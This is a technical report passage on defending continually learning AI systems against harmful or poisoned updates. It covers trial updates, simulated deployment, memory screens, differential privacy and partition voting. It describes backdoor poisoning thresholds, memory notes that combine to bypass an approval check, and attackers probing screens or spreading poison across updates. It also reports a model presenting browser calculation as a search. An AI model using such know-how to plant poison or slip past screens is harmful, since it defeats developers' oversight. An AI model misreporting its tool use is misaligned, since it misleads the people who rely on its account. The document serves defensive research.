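With a language model, a developer would normally try a whole batch of experience at once. The developer saves the current checkpoint, trains one copy on the usual data plus the batch and another on the usual data alone, and runs the same tests on both. The second copy shows how much of the change would have happened without the batch.

If the batch passes, the developer can release the updated model to a small share of users, compare their conversations with everyone else's, and extend the release in steps. Keeping the old checkpoint lets the developer go back, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

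*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before real ones use them. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. These tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that was missing the component that reads tool calls. However, tools that change records return made-up responses in the simulation, so the tests don't cover delays or real side effects. A batch of 100 can also easily miss rare faults. It has a 95% chance of showing a fault that occurs in 3% of conversations, but only about a 10% chance of showing one that occurs in 0.1%.

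Limited release can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways when a limited group inside the company used it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

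If a system updates every five hours and the developer notices a fault after two days, returning to the checkpoint before the fault discards nine or ten updates, including whatever the system learned correctly. Conversations with the faulty versions may still be in the queue of training candidates, and training on them could bring the fault back. The developer needs to remove or recheck those conversations, along with any notes the system saved in the meantime.

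### How many responses a trial needs

Suppose a model fails in a share p₁ of its responses without the candidate and p₂ with it. The number of responses needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table includes the cost of judging both models' responses at one cent each, the price estimated earlier for a language model judge:

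| Failure rate without the candidate | Failure rate with it | Responses per model | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,700 | $150 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 | $1,600 |
| 0.001% | 0.0015% | 7.8 million | $160,000 |
| 1.0% | 1.005% | 62 million | $1.2 million |

The first row is feasible for a batch. The last row is for a single conversation that raises the failure rate by 0.005 percentage points, which is its share of the 5-point rise from 1,000 faulty conversations in the earlier example. Trying conversations one at a time therefore won't work unless each has an unusually large effect.

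Because training runs vary, the developer also needs several runs of each kind to be confident that the candidate caused a difference.

Testing for more behaviors produces more false alarms. With 20 independent behaviors and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per behavior reduces the overall chance to about 5%, but the test in the first row of the table then requires about 14,700 responses per model.

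The developer can test with fewer responses by choosing prompts that often provoke the failure. About 290 responses per model are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate on such prompts from 20% to 30%. The result would show that the model has become more prone to the failure, but not how often users will encounter it.

Staged release provides test conversations from real users, but a short update cycle limits how many it can collect. A service with a million conversations a day has about 208,000 in five hours. Giving the new version to 4% of users would produce about 8,300 conversations, enough to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, the developer would have to give the new version to more than a third of users.

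### Splitting a failed batch

When a batch fails, the developer can look for the cause by splitting the batch in half and trying one half. If that half fails, it contains the harmful item. Otherwise, the item is in the other half. Each round halves the number of items left to check, so finding one harmful item among 1,024 takes ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Testing the items one by one would take up to 1,023 trials.

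Errors accumulate over the rounds. With the statistical settings above, a trial detects the harmful half 80% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless half about 2.5% of the time, counting only rises in the failure rate. Since the harmful item is equally likely to be in either half, the developer chooses correctly in about 89% of rounds, and the chance of ten correct choices in a row is about 30%. To find the right item 90% of the time, each round has to be about 99% reliable, which takes more responses.

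Splitting works best when one item has a large effect by itself. If the harm comes from many items, both halves may pass. For example, if a batch contains 250 documents that together plant a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues studied, each half would contain about 125 of them, close to the 100 that were too few to plant it in their experiments. Splitting can also separate items that are harmful only in combination, such as poison and the clean data that activates it.

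If the whole batch fails but both halves pass, the developer can try the batch again with a smaller part left out, such as an eighth, to see whether the harm disappears. But if the batch contains 500 poisoned documents and 250 are enough to cause the harm, leaving out a random eighth still leaves about 437. The developer may then have to reject the whole batch. Dividing the batch using attribution scores from the trial run could work better than splitting it into random halves.

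### Proxy models

A developer can also try the update on a proxy model, which is smaller than the real one or needs less compute. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how small a proxy can be. They trained language models of different sizes on ten different collections of text and measured each model's loss on six test datasets. A good proxy's losses rise and fall with the larger model's as the training data changes.

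The main comparison was between models with 57 million and 760 million weights. The small model took 175 times less computation to train. Its losses explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the large model's losses on four of the six tests. The figure was 89% for a varied collection of text called the Pile, and 65% for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. An even smaller model, which took 370 times less computation, still predicted the large model's losses well on four tests, but less reliably on SQuAD and a trivia test.

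A proxy can be useful even if it can't do the task. On two tests, some small models did no better than chance, yet their losses still tracked the large model's. The loss reflects small changes in the probability of an answer, even when the model still chooses the wrong one. A proxy might similarly show that a harmful response has become more likely before the proxy writes one, although the experiments did not test this.

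The saving would be smaller for a trial update. The proxy in the study had about 13 times fewer weights and trained on about 13 times less text, which together account for the factor of 175. If the developer trains the proxy on the same batch as the real model, the saving falls to a factor of about 13. Judging the responses also takes the same amount of work whichever model wrote them, so it may be better to measure how the update changes the probability of prewritten responses.

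Proxies can also help with data attribution. On a standard image classification task, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated attribution scores on proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the target model. The linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of training data, fell by at most about 10%, from 0.21 to 0.19. The proxies were almost as good as the large model, but neither predicted the effect well.

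All these results come from training models from scratch and measuring their loss or classification accuracy. A proxy may be less reliable for a small update that affects honesty or flattery, especially since hard-to-predict side effects transfer less often between models. A developer could use proxies to decide which batches to try first on the real model. It could also try some of the batches that the proxy passes, to find out how often the proxy misses harm.

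### Simulating a deployment

The test prompts matter as much as the trial update. Developers often write prompts to provoke particular faults, but such prompts may not resemble what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses real conversations instead:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations and remove information that identifies the users.
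2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use another model to search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior.
5. Grade the responses for known kinds and use the rates as forecasts.
6. If the new model is released, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

The researchers tested this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as writing prohibited sexual content or lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates.

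OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation was most useful for predicting large changes. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For prohibited content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before.

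But the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast overall, which is that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it was more accurate for 8. A routine update probably changes a model less than a new release does, so a forecast of no change would often be hard to beat. The simulation is still valuable for the occasional update that does change something, which is the kind a screen has to catch.

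The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users asked.

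This is encouraging for trial updates. A developer can run copies trained with and without the candidate data in the same simulation, so an error that affects both equally would largely cancel out in the comparison. This use is still untested, because the team compared successive models rather than updates with and without particular data.

Running both copies on the same conversations is also more reliable than comparing this week's misbehavior rate with last week's. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of that variation.

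Models also have trouble recognizing the simulation as a test, which matters because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it labeled almost all of the conventional tests as tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and databases. OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools and gives it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model imitating the tools lacked those resources, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time.

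Outsiders can run a less accurate version on public conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so a developer still needs separate tests that search for backdoor triggers and rare, severe failures.

### Trying out a memory

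Trying a candidate is much easier when it is a text note rather than training data, because the developer only has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the note. A single note can also have a large effect because the model reads it directly. If a note raises the failure rate on relevant tasks from 10% to 40%, about 29 responses with it and 29 without it are enough to detect the change. At the prices used earlier, with 5,000 tokens read and 500 written per response, this test costs about $3, including the judge.

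Choosing the test tasks is difficult because a note matters only when the system retrieves it. A note about invoices may have no effect in a hundred tests about travel. Its effect also depends on the other notes retrieved with it. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that a screen applied before a note is stored can compare it with existing notes, but has no access to later notes or the tasks that will cause the system to retrieve them together. For example, one note might say that trusted suppliers don't need a manager's approval, and a later one might add a new supplier to the trusted list. Each note could be reasonable on its own, but together they let the new supplier avoid the approval check.

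Even a note that is harmful by itself may not look suspicious. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a false network policy that reads exactly like a real one. Its recommendations include strict limits on what an agent may store and a record of where each note came from. An agent could then refuse to save any network policy that came from a web page, even if it sounded plausible.

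Memory screens can act when the agent stores a note, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts on one. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much four screens that act at storage or retrieval reduce an agent's performance when nobody is attacking. He ran the agent on five long conversations, three times each, and tested it on 255 questions per run.

| Screen | Harmless items withheld | Extra tokens |
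|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases before storing | none | 0% |
| Check of the source before storing | none | 0% |
| Language model reads each message before storing | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Language model reads each note on retrieval | 2.2% of decisions | 3.0% |

The source check's result means little because every message counted as coming from the user. Because the retrieval screen judged ten notes for each question, it withheld at least one note for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 rejected notes found good reason to reject only two. Bhowmik still detected no loss of accuracy from any screen, but the test could have missed losses of a few percentage points.

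The experiment also shows that comparing an agent with and without a screen, or with and without a note, can easily mislead. Accuracy on the same conversation varied by up to 3 points between identical runs, despite settings that should have made the model's answers repeatable. In one conversation, accuracy differed by 9 points between the agents with and without the source check, although the check had blocked nothing. An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the retrieval screen, but 2.9 of those points came from using a different model in that condition.

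A screen can also prevent the agent from learning anything. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a screen rejected all 23 candidate notes, so neither poisoned nor useful notes entered the memory.

### Letting evidence accumulate

A system can store a lesson and wait for more evidence before deciding whether to use it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a guardrail, a program that decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's action. The guardrail's weights never change; instead, users report some of its mistakes, and a language model turns the reports into general rules, such as one allowing even people in confidential roles to share public information.

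For each general rule, the system counts the cases that support it (s) and those that contradict it (c). It then calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule will be right:

confidence = a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

This Beta distribution describes which accuracy rates are plausible given the evidence, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. The table uses the 5th percentile as an example:

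| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Observed accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system would ignore the first rule and use the other two. A developer can set separate thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them. When similar cases have different correct answers, the system also writes narrower rules. It applies no threshold to these, but shows them to the guardrail with their counts.

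Kim and colleagues tested this on three collections of privacy and safety decisions, and deliberately reversed some of the users' reports. The scores combine both kinds of mistake, and 1 is perfect:

| System | No reports reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules without a threshold (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
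| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

At 20%, LiSA without its threshold scored 0.854. Using observed accuracy as the threshold gave 0.883, so accounting for the amount of evidence helped. With accurate reports, the threshold barely changed the average score.

The reversed reports were random, which favors this method because random errors tend to contradict one another. Coordinated attackers, however, could all support the same false rule. In the example above, twenty matching reports would raise confidence in that rule to 0.87 if each counted as a separate case. The system would therefore have to limit how much evidence any one person or group can supply.

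### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include some used in biometrics and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products. *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

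High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

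The EU has postponed these requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, changes other parts of Article 43 but keeps the exception for continued learning.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan with the application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application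 for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

Neither the EU's exception nor the FDA's plan requires a forecast for each piece of data. A manufacturer could instead commit in advance to a fixed set of tests, a limit on how much each result may change, and a comparison of every update with the version that regulators originally assessed.

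## Limiting what one datum can do, and what a full screen costs

Screening predicts or measures a candidate's effect on a model. A developer can also train in a way that limits the effect any candidate can have, whatever it contains. This requires no prediction, but it limits useful data as much as harmful data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but the same limit applies to poison. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider a training procedure M that includes random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set S of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

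P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare exceptions. If ε = 0.1, and ignoring δ, one datum can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105.

The same factor limits how much a candidate can change the average of any behavior measure that runs from 0 to 1. If the average rate of flattery would be 2% without the candidate, it will be between 1.81% and 2.21% with it, a change of at most about 0.2 percentage points. The developer knows this limit without reading the candidate, and it also applies to behaviors no one has thought to test.

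The guarantee weakens quickly as an attacker coordinates more data. For k data the factor is e^(kε), so when ε = 0.1, fifty coordinated data can change a probability by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. That bound would allow a 2% chance to become a certainty, so it guarantees almost nothing. Ma and colleagues also calculate how many data an attacker must change, which is at least 24 to make an outcome ten times as likely at the same ε. An attacker can also spread the attack over time, since one datum in each of fifty updates gives the same factor of 148. At Composer's pace, fifty updates take about ten days.

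### How clipping and noise enforce the limit

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, describe the standard training method:

1. Draw a random batch in which every datum has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute each datum's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σ × C to the total for each weight.
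4. Divide by the expected batch size and take a training step.

Step 2 applies the norm clipping that servers use in federated learning to each datum, so one datum can move the total by at most C. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the datum was included. If C is 1 and σ is 10, a total one standard deviation above its usual value, in the direction of the datum's gradient, is about 1.10 times as likely with the datum as without it. At four standard deviations the ratio is 1.48, but the noise is very rarely that large, and the allowance δ covers such cases.

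In reinforcement learning, a model may write several responses to one prompt. Clipping each response separately would let one prompt contribute several times the clipping limit C. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the responses into one gradient per prompt before clipping.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise hides useful lessons as well as harmful ones. The table draws on three studies. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned small models with and without differential privacy and tested them on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues taught GPT-J 6B about AI products newer than its original training data, then measured the share of its claims that were true. Google's *VaultGemma*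 (2025) describes a model trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining.

| Model and test | ε | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MNLI | 5 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MNLI | 5 | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-J 6B, true claims about new AI topics | 8 | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B (left) and VaultGemma 1B (right), trivia | 2 | 39.8% | 11.2% |

GPT-J's 31.6% is no better than the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning, so private training did not measurably improve its knowledge of these topics. The two models in the last row also differ in ways other than privacy. Google estimates that its VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

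Reinforcement learning did better. With ε = 8, Zhao and colleagues kept 85% to 90% of the usual improvement on two sets of math problems, but only 45% on a test of common sense. On one of the math sets, the noise needed for ε = 1 lowered the score by at most another 1.2 points. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy lost to noise in ordinary fine-tuning by updating only the layers that best tolerate it. This raised one small model's average accuracy from 65.0% to 67.3% at ε = 5, though they still describe the general gap between private and non-private fine-tuning as substantial.

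Most of these experiments give very weak guarantees against poison. At ε = 5, a single datum may change a probability by a factor of up to 148, and at ε = 8 by nearly 3,000. None of them used an ε as low as 0.1, which would require much more noise or much larger batches.

Private training may protect better than its guarantee implies. Noor and colleagues planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data and tried to make the models reveal them. After ordinary training, Llama revealed 64% of those that appeared ten times. Clipping without noise stopped nearly all of these leaks and barely reduced accuracy, but Llama revealed every item that appeared fifty times under this method. With noise at ε = 5, none of four models revealed any item in 9,600 attempts, although the formal limit for fifty copies is e²⁵⁰, which is too large to be meaningful. Leaking a phone number is different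 from acquiring a backdoor, but Ma and colleagues also found that their poisoning attacks on simpler models did less damage than the theoretical limit.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each datum's influence without adding noise. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many parts, based only on the example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every answer. An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

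Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 300 for another. Each inserted example can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap by at most two, so 199 insertions cannot change the result and 200 can at most produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two parts, so the guarantee covers about half as many alterations. The guarantee also applies to one answer at a time, and for an answer decided by 510 votes to 490 it would cover only nine insertions.

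More parts allow stronger guarantees, but each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy fell from 70% with 50 parts to 45% with 1,000. A second version assumes that attackers can change labels but not images, so every model can learn from all the images. Its accuracy with 1,000 parts was 89%. This version would suit a system with trustworthy conversations but untrustworthy ratings. In the experiments with the invented wag, however, the attacker also wrote the prompts.

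In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the method to a language model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and trained an adapter on each. For the median test question, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the tool call. Together, the adapted models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untrained model. Ghitu and Wicker did not compare this with one model trained on all the data.

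The main computational burden comes when people use the system, because every model must vote on every answer. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would restore the speed but not reduce the total computation. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

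Guarantees for longer text are weaker, because changing one word can change everything after it. With preference data split into 20 parts, the basic method guaranteed an average of about six tokens of a response against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine poisoned examples. Voting still helped against a practical attack that poisoned 10% of the data. In the worst case, a trigger made an ordinary model mention Tesla 49 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and voting reduced that increase to 6 points.

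*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defense can be more than a constant factor more robust than this kind of voting. But neither voting nor differential privacy corrects errors that many honest users teach. If flattery earns high ratings in every part of the data, every model learns to flatter and the vote is unanimous.

### User caps and reversible updates

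A cap on how much each user contributes is much simpler. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, studied Enron emails. The median sender had written two of the training records, but one had written 5,049, or about 2% of the total. With caps of 2, 5 and 10 records per sender, the trained model's perplexity (lower is better) was 23.0, 19.9 and 19.5, so raising the cap above five helped little. With a cap of ten, adding enough noise to guarantee ε = 8 for each sender raised perplexity by 9.0, to 28.5, whereas tightening the cap from ten to two raised it by only 3.5.

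Caps also reduce the trace a user leaves in the model. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) reports an attack for detecting whether a person's writing was in the training data. The attack's AUROC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents per person to almost 0.5, or chance level, with five. The same paper warns that caps are practical only when a system has many users. Caps also fail if one person can open many accounts. For shared conversations, *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) counts each one toward every participant's cap.

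A developer can also make updates easy to undo. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes storing an update as the difference between the old and new weights:

weights in use = old weights + λ × difference

Setting λ to 0 restores the old model exactly, and a value between 0 and 1 applies part of the update. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes a method that stores corrections to individual facts separately, so that deleting one leaves the others in place. An adapter with 17 million weights takes up about 34 megabytes, so a year of updates every five hours would need only about 60 gigabytes. But a developer will only undo an update after noticing the harm, and a hidden backdoor may show no sign of harm.

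### A million candidates a day

Suppose a system receives a million candidates a day, of which 10 are harmful. A screen with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9 of the 10 harmful candidates and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. Checking each flag for one minute would take about 21 people working eight hours a day. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below one in 100,000.

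The developer could simply reject everything flagged, which would discard only 1% of the data. That may be the best choice if the flagged candidates resemble the rest. If they contain most of the rare and useful lessons, a series of screens can save nearly all of them. The cheap checks examine everything, and later stages examine only what remains suspicious. In the example below, the second and third stages each have 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate:

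| Stage | Candidates examined | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks, duplicate removal, rules and classifier | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10,000 | $4 |
| Activation or gradient scores | 10,009 | 8 | 500 | up to $7 |
| Language model judge | 508 | 7 | 25 | $5 |
| Trial update on everything not rejected | 999,968, as one batch | tests the total effect | tests the total effect | $800 |

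The costs are based on the earlier estimates for each method. The developer must train the copy with the new data anyway, so the trial adds only the cost of training a second copy without it (about $650, the same as a million gradients) and of judging the test responses ($150). Repeating the runs to separate the effect from chance would cost more, but the whole series still costs far less than the $10,000 a day for a judge to read everything.

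The series rejects 32 candidates instead of 10,009, but it catches two fewer harmful ones. Running the later stages on everything, to find harm that the earlier checks missed, would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. The calculation assumes that the stages make independent mistakes, but the mistakes of the keyword filter and the judge were not independent in the tests on hidden preferences. A 5% false alarm rate at 90% recall is also optimistic for data whose effects do not show in the text.

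About three harmful candidates a day still reach the trial update. Its tests would almost certainly miss so few, and three may do no harm. But if they all come from one attacker, 250 will get through in about three months, compared with 25 days without screening. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents in a single training run, and no one knows whether 250 would also work when spread over hundreds of updates. The developer could guard against such a slow attack by keeping admitted data and periodically searching several months of it for patterns.

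### The methods compared

Compute is given below as a multiple of one training pass over the same data. The accuracy figures come from very different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Unit judged | Cost relative to the update | Best reported accuracy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and classifiers | Text and account records | One item | Less than 0.01 | AUROC of 0.9998 for separating bad career advice from good | Harm that does not show in the text |
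| Language model judge | Text | One item | About 15 | Removing what it flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to 0% | Harm that does not show in the text |
| Forecast from reading | Text and results of past training | A dataset | At least 6 for 1,000 examples, less for large datasets | AUROC of 0.80 | Single items |
| Activation scores | Weights | One item or a dataset | 0.05 to 0.12 per item | Explained 90% of the variation in concept changes from a preference dataset | Unnamed traits and distant side effects |
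| Influence functions | Weights and gradients | One item | About 1, plus the curvature calculation | Up to 86% of top-ranked sentences were relevant | Removing high-scoring items may not change behavior |
| Replay of training | The full training process | One item in a finished run | 3 to 5 per behavior, plus the run | Rank correlation of 0.97 | Scores may not apply to another run |
| Trial on a proxy model | A smaller model | A batch | About 0.08 for a model 13 times smaller | Explained up to 99% of the variation in the larger model's loss | Side effects that differ between models |
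| Trial update | The full training process | A batch | About 1, plus tests | Simulated deployment predicted the direction of 84% of large changes | Rare behaviors and unknown triggers |
| Screening device updates | Updates from devices | One device's update | About 0.03 for a classifier | Another method caught 95.5% of malicious updates | Harm in updates that look ordinary |
| Differential privacy | The full training process | Every item or user | Mostly a loss of accuracy | A proven limit of e^ε, apart from δ | Coordinated data |
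| Partition and vote | The full training process | Every item | Little extra training, but up to 500 times the work per answer | A median guarantee against 249 poisoned examples | Errors that most of the data share |

The relative costs depend on model size. For a model 100 times larger than the one Kowal and colleagues timed, the update and the activation and gradient scores would each cost roughly 100 times more. The judge would cost the same, so its relative cost would fall from about 15 to 0.15. A company with a very large model can therefore afford to have a judge read much more of its data.

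### Delay, unusual users and privacy

Screening also delays useful lessons. If users report that a coding model relies on an outdated library, the model will keep making the mistake until the correction passes every stage. In reinforcement learning, the delay also means training on older data, which can eventually make training unstable. If the model is updated every five hours, a one-day delay puts it about five updates past the version that produced the data.

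False alarms fall more heavily on some users than others. Suppose 1% of candidates come from speakers of a dialect, and the screen wrongly flags 20% of theirs but 0.8% of everyone else's. The overall false alarm rate is about 1%, but the dialect speakers account for about a fifth of the false alarms. The model then learns less from people it may already serve badly. If the groups are known, a developer can detect this by measuring the false alarm rate for each one.

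Differential privacy has a similar effect on rare knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model needed to see a fact several times before learning it, and at stricter privacy settings it failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tested. The method prevents a model from learning something that only one user knows, whether it is a phone number or the correct treatment for a rare disease.

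Most screens also intrude on privacy. A judge has to read private conversations, and so do the people who check its decisions. Keeping rejected candidates for later study creates a store of sensitive text. Storing gradients instead is not safe, since they can reveal the text they were computed from. Even limiting how much each user contributes requires a record of who contributed what. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but the developer still handles the original data unless training happens on users' devices.

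### Attackers who learn the screen

An attacker who can tell which candidates a screen admits can keep trying until one passes. If each new version has a 10% chance of passing, the attacker has a 90% chance of getting at least one through in 22 attempts. The attacker can then send more candidates like it, and the screen's 90% recall no longer applies. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that a language model can automate this search. A developer can make it harder by not telling users what was admitted, changing the screens from time to time and limiting how many attempts each account gets. But an attacker who can recognize a lesson in the model's later behavior can still infer some of what passed.

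The formal limits do not depend on hiding the data or the training method from the attacker. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the training data and the training procedure, including how it generates noise, but not the random numbers it draws. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the data, the model's design and the training settings. For a system that anyone can test repeatedly, a weak limit that holds against such an attacker may be more useful than a screen that performs well only on previously seen attacks.
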